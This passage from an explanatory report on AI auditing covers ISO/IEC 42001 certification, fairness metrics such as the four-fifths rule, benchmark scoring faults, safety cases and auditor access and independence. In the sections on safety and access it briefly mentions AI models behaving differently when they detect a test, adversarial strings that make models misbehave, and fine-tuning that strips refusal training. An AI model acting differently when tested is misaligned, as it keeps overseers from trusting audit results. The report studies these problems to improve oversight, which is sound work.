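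If the assessment does not mention pages, the auditors may accept the 1.0. They could also miss the employment gaps if the assessment does not mention them, since the statistical criteria require figures only for sex and ethnicity. The criteria generally require a fairness test from the past year, so an update soon after the audit could go untested for months.

A financial auditor can give one of four types of opinion, including a formal refusal to give an opinion, and investors know what each means. AI auditing has no such convention, and Lam and colleagues warn that people may find even a simple pass or fail hard to interpret. The audit report they propose would also state whether the auditor offers limited assurance or the higher level, reasonable assurance. Brundage and colleagues propose a different scale, called AI Assurance Levels, for frontier developers.

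### Certification under ISO/IEC 42001

The international standards bodies ISO and IEC published ISO/IEC 42001 in December 2023. It sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, responsibilities and routines an organisation uses to control its work on AI. According to *ISO 42001 explained*, a guide from the certification company DQS, the standard applies to any organisation that provides, develops or uses AI. It could therefore cover the hiring tool's vendor, which the three-layer approach exempts from a governance audit.

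Sensiba's *What Is ISO/IEC 42001?*, another commercial guide, explains that the standard requires an organisation to assess the risks and effects of its AI systems, manage changes to them, keep records, monitor results and keep improving. An annex lists controls, and the organisation must justify omitting any of them. The standard sets no minimum impact ratio or other fairness threshold.

Certification follows ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general standard for bodies that certify management systems. The certifier reviews the organisation's documents and readiness and then checks whether staff follow the documented routines. The organisation has to correct any major shortfall before it receives a certificate. The certificate normally lasts three years, with a surveillance audit at least once a year.

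Since July 2025, ISO/IEC 42006 has added requirements for those who certify AI management systems. According to IEC (2025), these help certifiers show that they are competent, consistent and reliable. BSI's *BS ISO/IEC 42006:2025* (2025) notes that this market is new and that certifiers' staff need specific skills. EVS's *New international standard sets rules for auditing AI management systems* (2025), a notice from Estonia's standards body, lists ethics, data quality, risk and transparency among the challenges the standard addresses. The standard partly provides the professional standards that Lam and colleagues found lacking in 2024. Lam and colleagues also want anyone to be able to look up the criteria for an audit, but ISO (2025) charges 159 Swiss francs for the standard's text.

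A certifier would be well placed to find the third fault in the hiring tool, because an auditor who asked for the records of the latest model update would see that nobody had repeated the fairness test. The certifier could easily miss the other two faults. A vendor that has never thought about page order or employment gaps can sincerely write an impact assessment that looks complete but mentions neither.

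An ISO 42001 certificate covers a vendor's management system, not the tool it sells. Under ISO/IEC 17021-1, companies may not display the certifier's mark on a product. An employer who reads "ISO 42001 certified" on the vendor's website may still think the software itself was assessed.

The table compares the four frameworks, with the three layers shown separately.

| Framework | Who audits | What they examine | Against what criteria | When | What comes out |
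|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ethics-based audit | An outsider, or staff outside the chain of command | Conduct, systems or both | The organisation's chosen principles | Ideally throughout a system's life | Findings on consistency with the principles |
| Governance layer | Independent outsiders | The model's developer | Good practice in managing quality and risk | Before the model's release | A confidential report with recommendations |
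| Model layer | Independent outsiders | The language model and its training data | Chosen characteristics, such as truthfulness | Before the model's release | A report on capabilities and limitations |
| Application layer | Independent outsiders | A product built on the model | Law, ethical principles and the model's intended uses | Before launch and continuously afterwards | Findings on legality and effects, with a public summary |
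| Criterion audit | An outside auditor | Evidence about one system | Published criteria based on a law or standard | When a law or client requires it | A public opinion and certification of the outcome |
| ISO/IEC 42001 certification | A certification body | The organisation's management system | The standard's requirements | At the start, then at least once a year | A certificate |

### Should auditors examine the process or the product?

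Some researchers use "audit" narrowly, for tests of a system's outputs, while others use it broadly, for checks on how an organisation develops and manages its systems. Auditors can miss a harmful product if they check only the process, or bad practices that will make the next product worse if they test only the current one.

Supporters of process audits can point out that a product test describes one version at one time. The vendor could correct the page order this week and introduce a new bias with next month's update. A process audit also covers future updates and products the vendor hasn't built yet. The FDA reasoned similarly when it extended its quality rules from manufacturing to design.

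The argument for product audits is that the tool's decisions harm applicants, however good the vendor's paperwork is. An organisation can also report following a routine without benefiting much from it, as Ontario's hospitals did with the surgical checklist.

The disagreement is partly about how reliably good practices lead to good products. AI vendors lack aviation's long accident records, so passing a process audit is weaker evidence about a hiring tool than about an aircraft. Product tests, however, find only what somebody has thought to measure. The vendor's own fairness test was a product test, and its result of 1.0 hid two of the three faults.

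The three-layer approach and the criterion audit combine the two methods differently. In Mökander and colleagues' three-layer approach, outsiders test the technology and inspect the developer. In Lam and colleagues' preferred version of the criterion audit, outsiders check tests that the vendor designed and ran, so the audit may lack tests that the vendor didn't think of.

It would be sensible for a certifier to check that the hiring tool's vendor retests it after every update, and for an independent tester to submit pairs of CVs that differ in one detail. The tester should choose the dates and details without telling the vendor, just as the engineers in Gujarat arrived unannounced.

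### How seldom audits cover whole systems

Two of the hiring tool's faults come from how its parts interact. The page order does harm because of how recruiters read the list, and the employment gaps matter because the vendor uses a general-purpose model to judge people. An auditor who tested only the model could miss both.

In *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link*, Davis, Martin and Moon (2026) looked for AI audits that examine such connections. They gathered 4,259 documents, removed 1,443 duplicates and 25 retracted papers, and kept 58 of the remaining 2,791, or about 2%. This is not an estimate of the share of AI audits that cover whole systems, because the search terms were broad enough to include papers about using AI to audit something else, and nearly two-thirds of the 58 only propose or outline an audit.

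Davis and colleagues distinguish connections between the parts of one system, between a system and its surroundings, and between two AI systems. In the 58 documents, they found only three qualities specific to these connections. Six documents assessed compatibility, or whether the parts work together. Five assessed completeness, for example whether an audit covers all the settings where people use the system. Four assessed oversight, or who has the authority to make and overrule decisions. Some audits presented as covering a system measured only its model. One audit of melanoma classification software relied on measures such as sensitivity, the share of true cases a model detects.

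Connections between AI systems received the least attention, although the hiring tool depends on such a connection. Fewer than 30% of the documents covered general-purpose, generative or multimodal AI. Those that did usually assessed the model and the product separately, and the model's developer rarely worked with the company that built the product. The feedback between layers that Mökander and colleagues consider essential therefore seems to be rare even in research. The EU AI Act distinguishes general-purpose models from the systems built on them, but Davis and colleagues found little guidance in it on how to audit the connection between the two.

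Fewer than 5% of the documents refer to an established standard or certification. This probably understates the role of standards in commercial practice, because Davis and colleagues excluded ISO standards themselves, relied mainly on academic databases and finished searching in November 2024, less than a year after ISO/IEC 42001 was published. They also cite another study, in which 57.3% of responsible AI measures targeted the model and only 3% targeted the full system.

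Limited access explains part of the pattern. Nearly three-quarters of the audits took an internal approach, and only about a quarter directly involved outside suppliers. In the case of the hiring platform Pymetrics, auditors examined only one product because they lacked access to the company's other tools. An auditor invited in by the hiring tool's vendor would face a similar limit. She could show that the tool marks down CVs with employment gaps, but she would need the developer's permission to look for the cause in its model.

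## How is a principle turned into something an auditor can test?

The hiring tool's vendor defines fairness as an impact ratio of at least 0.8 between women and men. This rule depends on earlier decisions, such as which outcome to count, how to handle missing data, and whether the tool passes when there are too few applicants to be sure. The auditor has to make any of these decisions that the vendor leaves open.

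### From fairness to a ratio

The impact ratio is a group's selection rate (the share of its applicants that the tool selects) divided by the highest rate of any group. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which 100 men and 100 women apply for a job, and the tool advances 50 of the men and 40 of the women. The selection rates are 0.5 for men and 0.4 for women, so the impact ratio for women is 0.4 / 0.5 = 0.8.

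The figure of 0.8 comes from the four-fifths rule, part of the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which four US federal agencies adopted in 1978. Under the rule (Code of Federal Regulations, 2024), a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate generally counts as evidence of adverse impact, meaning that a practice disproportionately excludes a group. The tool in the example just passes, but with 39 women instead of 40 it would fail, because the ratio would be 0.78.

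The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces many US laws against discrimination at work, has called the rule "merely a rule of thumb". A smaller gap than the rule specifies can still count as adverse impact if it is both statistically and practically significant, or if the employer discouraged women from applying. A larger gap may not count if the numbers are small and the difference is not statistically significant, or if a special recruitment drive attracted an unusual pool of applicants. An employer can also defend a practice that has an adverse impact by showing that it is related to the job and necessary for the business.

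The ratio also depends on which outcome the vendor counts. If a tool passes 98% of men and 96% of women, the ratio is 0.98, well above the four-fifths threshold, but the tool rejects women twice as often as men (4% against 2%). A tool that selects 2% of men and 1% of women has a ratio of 0.5, well below the threshold, although the rates differ by only one percentage point. *The Four-Fifths Rule for Assessing Adverse Impact* (2004) describes the rule as intuitively appealing but finds many ambiguities in its definition and use.

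Some tools score each applicant and leave the employer to choose a cut-off. For these tools, New York City's hiring law replaces the selection rate with the share of each group that scores above the median. Gerchick and colleagues consider this unrealistic because few employers use the median as their cut-off. The vendor's tool could place equal numbers of men and women above the median and still list 15 men and 5 women on its first page.

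### Small numbers and missing data

Another 200 applicants would probably give a different ratio, even if the tool stayed the same. A 95% confidence interval shows how much the ratio could plausibly vary by chance. The usual calculation takes the logarithm of the ratio, which here has a standard error of √(1/40 − 1/100 + 1/50 − 1/100) ≈ 0.158. Dividing and multiplying 0.8 by e^(1.96 × 0.158), or about 1.36, gives an interval from 0.59 to 1.09. The results are therefore compatible both with a tool that selects women at 59% of the men's rate and with one that slightly favours women.

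With 10,000 applicants in each group and the same selection rates, the interval narrows to between 0.78 and 0.83, so an auditor still can't tell whether the tool's true ratio is above or below 0.8. A hundred times as many applicants make the interval about ten times narrower, because its width shrinks with the square root of the sample size. The interval that *Confidence Intervals for Testing Disparate Impact in Fair Learning* (2018) derives for the ratio itself shrinks at the same rate.

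Ferrara (2026) argues in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* that checking one ratio against a fixed threshold raises false alarms in small groups and misses real gaps in large ones. Suppose a tool selects 5,000 of 10,000 men and 4,500 of 10,000 women. The ratio of 0.9 passes a threshold of 0.8, even though the tool selects 500 fewer women and chance is very unlikely to explain the gap. False alarms become more common when auditors examine combinations of sex, race and age, because each combination covers fewer people.

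*Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (2025), part of Ferrara's thesis, replaces the fixed threshold with two statistical tests. For large groups, it compares the gap in selection rates with the gap's standard error. For small groups, where that comparison is unreliable, it simulates many selection rates consistent with the data. Ferrara also works out the smallest disparity an audit could detect in a group of a given size. If the group is too small to reveal the disparity that matters, the auditor should report that there is too little data to tell, rather than record a pass.

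A significance test cannot entirely replace the pass mark. With a million applicants in each group, the difference between selection rates of 50% and 49.8% would be statistically significant, but few people would call it unfair.

These calculations also assume that the vendor knows every applicant's sex. Suppose another 20 people applied, left the question about sex blank and were rejected. If all 20 were women, the women's selection rate would be 40/120, or 0.33, and the impact ratio would fall from 0.8 to 0.67. If all 20 were men, the ratio would rise to 0.96. Collecting more applications would not remove this uncertainty if the same share of people left the question blank.

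Gerchick and colleagues recommend that auditors report how far missing data could change the result. If a group has *a* known applicants, of whom *s* were selected, and *x* other applicants did not state their group, the group's selection rate is between *s* / (*a* + *x*) and (*s* + *x*) / (*a* + *x*). The rate is lowest if everyone who gave no answer belonged to the group and was rejected, and highest if they all belonged to it and were selected. The researchers concede that neither extreme is likely. The limits are still worth reporting, because missing data were common in New York's published audits.

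### Setting a pass mark

Because of this uncertainty, "at least 0.8" can have at least three meanings. The table applies each one to a tool that selects 50 of 100 men.

| Rule | Result if the tool selects 40 of 100 women | Fewest women it must select to pass |
|---|---|---|
| The measured ratio must be at least 0.8 | Pass | 40 |
| The whole 95% interval must be above 0.8 | Fail | 53 |
| The tool fails only if the whole interval is below 0.8 | Pass | 28 |

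The second rule favors applicants when the evidence is uncertain, but it is so strict with a small sample that a tool selecting 50 men and 50 women would fail. The third favors the vendor, and also rewards it for testing on few people. Which rule is right depends on whether it is worse to approve an unfair tool or to block a fair one, and statistics cannot determine that.

A vendor that has already seen the results can pick whichever rule, dataset or model version gives the best figure. Gerchick and colleagues cite the term "discrimination-hacking" for choosing the dataset or model version this way. The term is an analogy to scientists trying different analyses until one yields a significant result.

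The 0.8 threshold is a convention. New York's law requires employers to publish impact ratios but sets no minimum. The federal guidelines are also losing official support. According to NT Lakis' *OPM Removes Uniform Guidelines References From Federal Hiring Regulations*, the US Justice Department concluded in June 2026 that their approach to adverse impact is inconsistent with Title VII, the part of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 that covers employment. The OPM, the federal government's personnel office, then removed references to the guidelines from its own hiring rules.

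The EEOC published guidance on adverse impact in AI tools, *Title VII and AI*, in 2023, but it now plans to rescind its part of the federal guidelines. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the proposal went to the White House for review. The National Law Review gives the official timetable as a final rule in November 2026, to take effect in January 2027. Title VII itself would still restrict practices that have an adverse impact. A vendor that wants to keep the 0.8 threshold should therefore write it and the method of calculation into its own audit criteria rather than cite the federal guidelines, which the main enforcement agency may soon have abandoned.

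### Why fairness measures conflict

The impact ratio captures only one meaning of fairness. The choice of measure was central to a dispute over COMPAS, software that scores how likely a criminal defendant is to reoffend. ProPublica, an investigative news organisation, found that black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to have been labelled high risk. Northpointe, which made COMPAS, replied that people labelled high risk were about equally likely to reoffend whatever their race. In *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, Chouldechova (2017) used records of 6,150 defendants from Broward County, Florida, to show that both findings were correct, and that the equal reoffending rates Northpointe cited made a disparity like the one ProPublica found unavoidable.

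The proof uses four quantities, measured separately for each group:

- the base rate, p, is the share of people who reoffend;
- precision, PPV, is the share of those labelled high risk who reoffend;
- the false negative rate, FNR, is the share of reoffenders whom the tool labels low risk;
- the false positive rate, FPR, is the share of non-reoffenders whom the tool labels high risk.

They are related by the formula

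FPR = p / (1 − p) × (1 − PPV) / PPV × (1 − FNR).

To see why, take a group of N people. Of these, pN reoffend, and the tool correctly labels pN(1 − FNR) of them as high risk. For every correct high-risk label there are (1 − PPV) / PPV wrong ones, so multiplying this ratio by pN(1 − FNR) gives the number of wrong high-risk labels. Dividing that number by the (1 − p)N people who do not reoffend gives the false positive rate.

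In the following invented example, the tool has the same precision and false negative rate for both groups, but the base rates differ.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Reoffend (base rate) | 500 (50%) | 400 (40%) |
| Correctly labelled high risk | 300 | 240 |
| Wrongly labelled high risk | 100 | 80 |
| Precision | 300 / 400 = 75% | 240 / 320 = 75% |
| False negative rate | 200 / 500 = 40% | 160 / 400 = 40% |
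| False positive rate | 100 / 500 = 20% | 80 / 600 = 13.3% |

A person in group A who does not reoffend is one and a half times as likely to get the high-risk label as one in the other group. The developer could bring group A's false positive rate down to 13.3%, but then the tool's miss rate or its precision would have to differ between the groups. If precision stayed at 75%, the tool would miss 60% of group A's reoffenders instead of 40%. If it still missed 40%, its precision for group A would rise to 82%, so a high-risk label would indicate a higher chance of reoffending in group A than in the other group.

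In the COMPAS data, the base rates of reoffending were 51% for black defendants and 39% for white defendants. With equal precision and equal false negative rates, the formula gives black defendants a false positive rate about 1.6 times that of white defendants. COMPAS also missed a smaller share of black reoffenders than white ones, which widened the gap. Better engineering does not remove the conflict unless the predictions become perfect or the base rates become equal.

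The base rates may be wrong. If the police arrest one group more readily for the same conduct, recorded reoffending will exaggerate the difference. A hiring tool has a similar problem if its vendor uses biased managers' ratings to decide who is a good employee.

The table could also describe job applicants, with "do the job well" in place of "reoffend" and "shortlisted" in place of "high risk". The tool then shortlists 40% of group A and 32% of group B, so it passes the four-fifths rule with a ratio of exactly 0.8. Good applicants have the same chance of being shortlisted in both groups, and shortlisted applicants are equally likely to be good in both. But unsuitable applicants are more likely to be shortlisted if they belong to group A. The tool would therefore fail an audit that tested for equal error rates and pass one that used any of the other measures.

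Which measure matters most depends partly on what happens to people afterwards. Chouldechova considers equal selection rates well suited to employment but hard to justify for predicting crime. A high-risk label does much less harm if it leads to extra support than if it leads to a longer sentence. The word "fairness" doesn't specify a measure, so the vendor has to tell the auditor which one it means, and preferably why it rejected the others.

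### Does the test measure what the principle names?

Construct validity is how well a test measures what people think it measures. Psychologists developed the idea for qualities such as intelligence, which nobody can observe directly. They check whether a test's results agree with other measures of the same quality, differ from measures of other qualities, and predict outcomes that the quality should affect. Nobody can observe fairness or truthfulness directly either, so tests of them need similar evidence.

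The impact ratio measures whether a tool selects groups at similar rates, which is only part of what most people mean by fair hiring. It leaves out people whom a job advertisement discouraged from applying, and it doesn't show whether those selected are suited to the job. Burrows (2026), a former chair of the EEOC, writes in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* that the question for any screening device under civil rights law is "does it actually measure what the job requires?" A tool that selected men and women at random at the same rate could have an impact ratio of 1.0 without measuring anything about the job.

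Biases can also cancel out. Suppose a tool takes points from women for gaps in employment but gives them extra points for a certain degree. The shortlist may contain equal numbers of women and men, although the tool scores them by different standards. Ferrara proposes measuring how much each feature contributed to each applicant's score, then training a second model to predict the applicant's sex from those contributions. If the predictions are better than chance, the tool treats women and men differently. This strict test would probably also flag a tool that rewards experience if the men who applied had more of it, and someone would have to decide whether that difference was legitimate.

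A group ratio also cannot show which applicants a tool treated unfairly. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (Barach, 2026) presents a way to check individual decisions. The auditor changes an applicant's protected characteristics, and features closely linked to them, to those of the favoured group, then scores the application again. If a rejection becomes an acceptance, the auditor has a specific decision to investigate. In a test on US census records, reviewing 5% of decisions this way found 55% of the people harmed, compared with 6% when reviewers chose cases by group membership.

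That result is weaker than it looks, because Barach counts as harmed the people whose outcome changes when the tool scores them again, so the test largely checks the method against its own definition of harm. The census records also concern income rather than job applications. A more useful result is that correcting the flagged decisions raised the impact ratio substantially but not to parity, because features that counted as merit were correlated with the protected characteristics. A vendor that removes sex and its obvious substitutes from its data may therefore still have a disparity.

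### Five ways to get a false result

Auditors can choose a valid measure and still get a false result because of faults in their own software. Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026), in *Auditing the Audit*, found this while checking five safety benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions, on two small language models, Qwen-2.5-7B and Mistral-7B. Their method was to edit the questions and see how the scores changed. A change of format or wording should make little difference, whereas a change to what the question is really about should matter if the benchmark measures what it claims to. They ran into five kinds of failure:

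1. **Edits that had no effect.** On two benchmarks, the software relabelled the answer options in a form that the scoring program never read. The model received every relabelled question unchanged, so its answers looked perfectly stable.
2. **Answers the software could not read.** On TruthfulQA, a benchmark of truthfulness, a program recognised only 44% of Qwen's answers and marked the rest wrong. Edits to the questions changed how many answers it could read, so the audit was partly measuring the program instead of the model.
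3. **Scoring that broke the benchmark's rules.** CrowS-Pairs contains pairs of sentences, one more stereotyped than the other. The software took the stereotyped sentence as the correct answer. Mistral's score of 0.99 therefore looked like excellent fairness, but meant that it preferred the stereotype almost every time.
4. **Wrong margins of error.** The original and edited versions of a question belong together, but the software sampled them separately when it calculated uncertainty. This breaks the link between them and makes the margin of error unreliable.
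5. **A result that can mean opposite things.** On BBQ, a benchmark of social bias, Qwen's score did not change when the software swapped the demographic groups in the questions. A fair model should behave this way, but so would a model on which the benchmark does not work. Qwen got 34% of the three-option questions right, about what it would get by guessing.

The third kind took two other forms. In one, TruthfulQA's correct answers always came first, which would inflate the score of any model that tends to pick the first option. Qwen scored a perfect 1.000. In the other, the program looked for two possible answers among the 50 words the model was most likely to produce next. Usually neither was there, so the program defaulted to the most common answer. The researchers had introduced this fault while repairing the first kind, and noticed it only because they inspected the model's probabilities.

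None of these faults was visible in the final figures. Li and colleagues therefore propose six checks, including whether each edit reaches the scoring program, whether the model beats guessing by a clear margin, and whether every repair comes with a test for the fault it was meant to fix. None of their ten combinations of model and benchmark could pass all six, because two of the checks were not yet fully in place, so these failures do not show that the benchmarks are invalid.

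This is one team's account of its own software, with 200 questions per benchmark, so it cannot show how common such faults are elsewhere. The models are also small and dated, but this matters little because most of the faults were in the audit, not the models. The researchers want auditors to publish a log of every fault they find, including the wrong figure it produced and how much the repair changed that figure. If an audit reported only the corrected score for Mistral, readers would not learn that the earlier, wrong score of 0.99 had looked convincing.

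### Safety and tolerable risk

Safety is harder to reduce to a number than fairness. A system can cause harm in many ways, some of which nobody has foreseen, and the worst failures may be too rare to appear in a test. If a system passes 1,000 tests, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 0.3%, at 95% confidence. At a million uses a day, that would mean about 3,000 failures daily. Ruling out a rate above one in a million would take about three million tests that are representative of real use, without a single failure. Recent AI models can also behave differently when they detect a test, as Volkswagen's cars did, so even a long run of good results may be misleading.

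Auditors may therefore have to judge a safety case, an evidence-based argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. For the tool that screens reports of suspected child abuse, Company X might argue that staff will overlook no more children in danger with the tool than without it. The argument could rest on the claims that the tool recognises most dangerous cases, that staff still read the reports it scores as low risk, and that the agency will notice if the tool's accuracy declines. Each claim needs its own evidence, such as test results for the first and records of staff work for the second.

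The auditor looks for the weakest claim. If busy staff stop reading low-scored reports, the argument fails even though the accuracy figures are correct. This kind of argument can cover people and procedures that a benchmark leaves out, but it is also easier to slant. The company that writes it wants approval, and two competent auditors may disagree about whether it is convincing. It would help to have someone argue the opposite case and to agree in advance what evidence would defeat the original.

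Somebody still has to decide what "safe enough" means. To find more of the children in danger, the screening tool has to wrongly flag more families. Aviation regulators could set a numerical limit because they agreed on what counts as a catastrophe and could count the hours flown. A child welfare agency would need one limit for missed children and another for needless investigations, and it has no common unit for comparing the two harms.

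Current practice is one possible standard. Missing 10 of every 100 children in danger might be tolerable if staff without the tool miss 20, but not if they miss 5. The agency would need to measure how many children its staff miss before it introduces the tool, because afterwards it may be impossible to tell which cases they would have caught on their own. The comparison sets only a minimum. If staff now miss 20 children in 100, a tool that misses 19 is an improvement, but the agency may reasonably refuse to call it safe.

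## What must auditors see, and who should choose and pay them?

An auditor needs access to the hiring tool to test it, and anyone who relies on her findings needs to know whether she was free to report problems. Her access and her freedom usually both depend on the vendor she is auditing, which decides what she may see and often whether to hire her.

### Levels of access

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes four kinds of access. The table applies them to the hiring tool and the language model behind it.

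| Access | What the auditor gets | What she could find out | What would remain unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queries only ("black-box") | She submits CVs and sees the scores | Whether two CVs that differ only in an employment gap get different scores | Why the scores differ, and whether CVs she did not try would fare worse |
| Partial internals ("grey-box") | Some internal figures, such as the probability of each possible answer | Whether a rejection was clear-cut or nearly went the other way | What in the model led to the rejection |
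| The full model ("white-box") | The weights, the calculations inside the model, and the ability to retrain it | Whether the model registers an applicant's sex even when the CV omits it | What the developer knew, and how recruiters use the scores |
| Documents and staff ("outside-the-box") | Code, training data, earlier test results and help from engineers | Who chose the data, and whether anyone repeated the fairness test after an update | How the current version behaves |

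Auditors can settle many questions about outcomes by querying the system. Cen and Alur (2024) consider queries the minimum for an informative audit in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, because training data and code do not determine how the finished model will behave. With queries, an auditor can try cases that have not yet arisen, use the same test on several vendors' tools, and repeat it after each update. Cen and Alur add that software, unlike a hiring manager, cannot misreport its preferences. That is true only if the auditor queries the version that customers use and the system doesn't detect the test, as Volkswagen's cars did with emissions tests.

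Queries provide much weaker evidence that a rare failure does not exist. Nobody can try every possible CV, so the auditor has to guess which ones matter. With access to the full model, she can calculate how a small change to an input would alter the output, and use this to search for failures. Such searches can turn up apparently nonsensical strings that no person would think to type but that make a language model misbehave. She can also retrain the model slightly. Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, but retraining on a small number of harmful examples can undo much of that training and reveal what the model can still do.

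Full access can also provide evidence that a fault is absent. Casper and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that may pander to its users' politics. An auditor limited to queries can only check whether it seems to pander in particular conversations. An auditor with full access can train a second program to predict, from the model's internal calculations, whether the user claimed to be conservative or liberal. If the program can't do this, the chatbot is probably not adjusting its answers to the user's politics. But the program may be too weak, and Casper and colleagues concede that these methods are imperfect.

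Auditors can learn from documents and staff about decisions that no test of the model would explain. Cen and Alur cite Facebook, whose news feed from about 2017 gave an emoji reaction five times the weight of a "like". The company's data scientists later found that posts drawing angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation. Facebook did not detect the problem until 2019, and the public learned of it from a whistleblower in 2021. An auditor who had read the ranking formula in 2017 could have asked the company to justify the fivefold weight, although she could not have predicted from the formula alone what users would see.

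The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest. Cen and Alur accept that queries are sometimes not enough, but they doubt that auditors often need to see the whole development process, because tailoring a check to every system would be slow and expensive. Auditors can calculate an impact ratio from selection records or queries alone, but they need much more to verify a claim that a model cannot help anyone make a weapon.

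How much evidence an auditor receives also depends on who has the burden of proof. The rule that a hiring tool fails only if the whole confidence interval for its impact ratio is below 0.8 presumes that the tool complies. A tool that selects 50 of 100 men and 30 of 100 women passes, but it would fail if the vendor handed over ten times as many records with the same selection rates. Cen and Alur point out that vendors have a reason to supply more evidence if they have to prove compliance instead.

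### Trade secrets, security and privacy

Companies object that deeper access could expose trade secrets, help someone steal a model or reveal personal data. In 2021, while lobbying on the EU AI Act, Google argued that there would always be better ways to verify an AI system than inspecting its source code directly. The fear of theft is reasonable for the most capable models, since a company cannot take back a stolen copy and the thief could retrain it for misuse.

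Trade secrecy is a weaker reason to refuse access. In *Outsider Oversight*, Raji and colleagues compared 13 audit and inspection schemes, from organic food labels to nursing homes, and found that all gave auditors some access to confidential information.

Several safeguards would let auditors examine a model without taking a copy. An auditor can send tests through an interface to the developer's computers and get back only the results. The US standards institute NIST already protects companies' models in a similar way when it tests face recognition. Under another proposal, auditors would develop their tests on a mock model and mock data before the tests are run on the real ones. Some results could still help an auditor reconstruct the weights, so Casper and colleagues suggest a process for settling disputes over particular requests. They describe designing an interface that is both flexible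 and secure as an open research problem.

An auditor can instead work in a secure room at the developer's offices. The International Atomic Energy Agency, for instance, employs over 300 inspectors from about 80 countries to visit nuclear facilities. Auditors who leak can face penalties under contracts and professional rules, as they do in finance. Casper and colleagues argue that employees may pose a greater risk of leaks than auditors, because AI companies regularly try to recruit each other's researchers. Even so, *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) reports that most outside evaluations of frontier models are done without access to the developers' live internal systems.

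For the hiring tool, the most sensitive material is the applicants' records. EU data protection law allows only access that is necessary and proportionate. The auditor could write a test, have the vendor run it on its own servers, and receive only totals for each group. This would protect the applicants, but the auditor would have to trust that the vendor used the right records.

### Who employs, chooses and pays the auditor?

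Auditors with the most access are often the least free to publish their results. In *Who Audits the Auditors?*, Costanza-Chock, Raji and Buolamwini (2022) identified 438 people and 189 organisations involved in AI audits. They surveyed 152 people, 56 of whom had taken part in an audit, and interviewed leading practitioners. No internal auditor reported lacking necessary access to data or technical details, but 58% of second-party auditors and 50% of third-party auditors did. Half of the third-party auditors always disclosed their results, while 30% of internal and second-party auditors could disclose theirs at most half the time.

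These percentages are rough, because the survey reached only 12 internal, 16 second-party and 11 third-party auditors, most of them in the United States. The evidence of a general lack of openness is clearer. When the researchers asked 43 auditors for a link to their work, only four provided any results, and some blamed confidentiality agreements with clients. Auditors also had little power to get problems fixed. Of 43, 28 said the audited organisation had not committed to fixing problems within a set time, and 80% had recommended changes that nobody made.

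An auditor can work for a separate firm and still depend on the company that chooses her. Raji and colleagues cite research on car inspections that found owners who could choose their inspector favoured lenient ones. Testing stations with more services to sell to drivers were also more likely to pass cars that exceeded emissions limits. In nearly 17,000 supplier audits, auditors were more lenient towards sites they had inspected before. Auditors can be lenient in these ways without being bribed. In Gujarat, false readings fell sharply when plants no longer chose or paid their auditors, although the same experiment also introduced rechecks and bonuses.

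The hiring platform Pymetrics paid for its audit and helped decide which questions the auditors would ask. Its employees co-authored the resulting paper. When Pymetrics marketed the work as a third-party audit, many researchers protested in an open letter. The audit included tests of the company's code, and the paper described the method and results in full, so readers could judge the work. Calling it a third-party audit was still misleading, because Pymetrics had helped set the terms.

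Frontier developers also have considerable influence over who examines their models. Stelling and colleagues note that OpenAI, in its safety framework, promises outside evaluations only when it considers them warranted and they are available and feasible. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* (2026) traced every evaluation cited in 75 public system cards, the reports that developers publish about their models, to its evaluator and funders. Of 519 evaluations, 68% were internal. The same few outside evaluators appeared in different developers' cards, and some received money from developers they helped to evaluate. A small set of philanthropic, corporate and government sources provided the funding, which was significantly more concentrated than chance would explain.

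Those figures count a brief test the same as a month of expert work, and cover only the relationships that evaluators and funders disclose. Concentrated funding does not prove bias, and a foundation with no stake in a product launch is probably a better funder than the company that wants to launch it. But if one or two large funders lost interest, or underestimated the same risk, much of the outside scrutiny could disappear.

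### Whose tools and records?

Companies now use AI agents, systems that plan and act with little supervision, both to do work and to check it. An auditor with no financial tie to the company may still use the same AI model as the agent under audit, or rely on logs that the company can edit. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (Ghanem and Al-Bander, 2026) therefore proposes three scales for grading independence, each running from 0 to 3. The table describes the lowest and highest grades on each scale.

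| What is graded | Grade 0 | Grade 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Control of the auditor | The agent or its operators review their own work | A third party appoints and pays the auditor, who has enforceable rights of access |
| Shared technology | The auditor uses the same model, software and hosting as the audited agent | The two share no trained component, and fixed, non-AI code repeats the important checks |
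| Evidence | The agent's own account of what it did | Records from protected hardware, which even the AI provider cannot fabricate undetected |

An audit's overall grade is the lowest of its three grades. If a regulator appoints an auditor who runs the company's own model on the agent's own account, the grades are 3, 0 and 0, so the overall grade is 0.

Shared technology matters because similar models tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose the working agent and the auditing agent each miss 10% of faults. If their misses are independent, both miss the same 1% of faults (0.1 × 0.1). If their misses have a correlation of ρ, that share rises to 0.01 + 0.09ρ. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite a panel of nine AI judges from seven model families that provided only about as much information as two independent judges. This implies a correlation of about 0.44, since 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.44) ≈ 2. At that correlation,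 both agents would miss the same 5% of faults, five times the independent rate. The panel judged AI-generated text rather than conducting audits, so the 5% estimate is only a rough guide.

Ghanem and Al-Bander also modelled an agent that checks invoices. In one case, an internal audit team uses a second agent from the same model family and reads the provider's logs. Ghanem and Al-Bander assume that the second agent misses about 90% of what the first one missed, and that the team reports 60% of what it finds. The audit then reveals about 0.1 × 0.6 = 6% of the faults in two of the four categories studied. It reveals none in the other two, because detecting those faults would require records that the operator cannot secretly alter. With an outside firm, a different vendor's model, fixed rules and protected records, the audit reveals an average of 84% of faults across the four categories.

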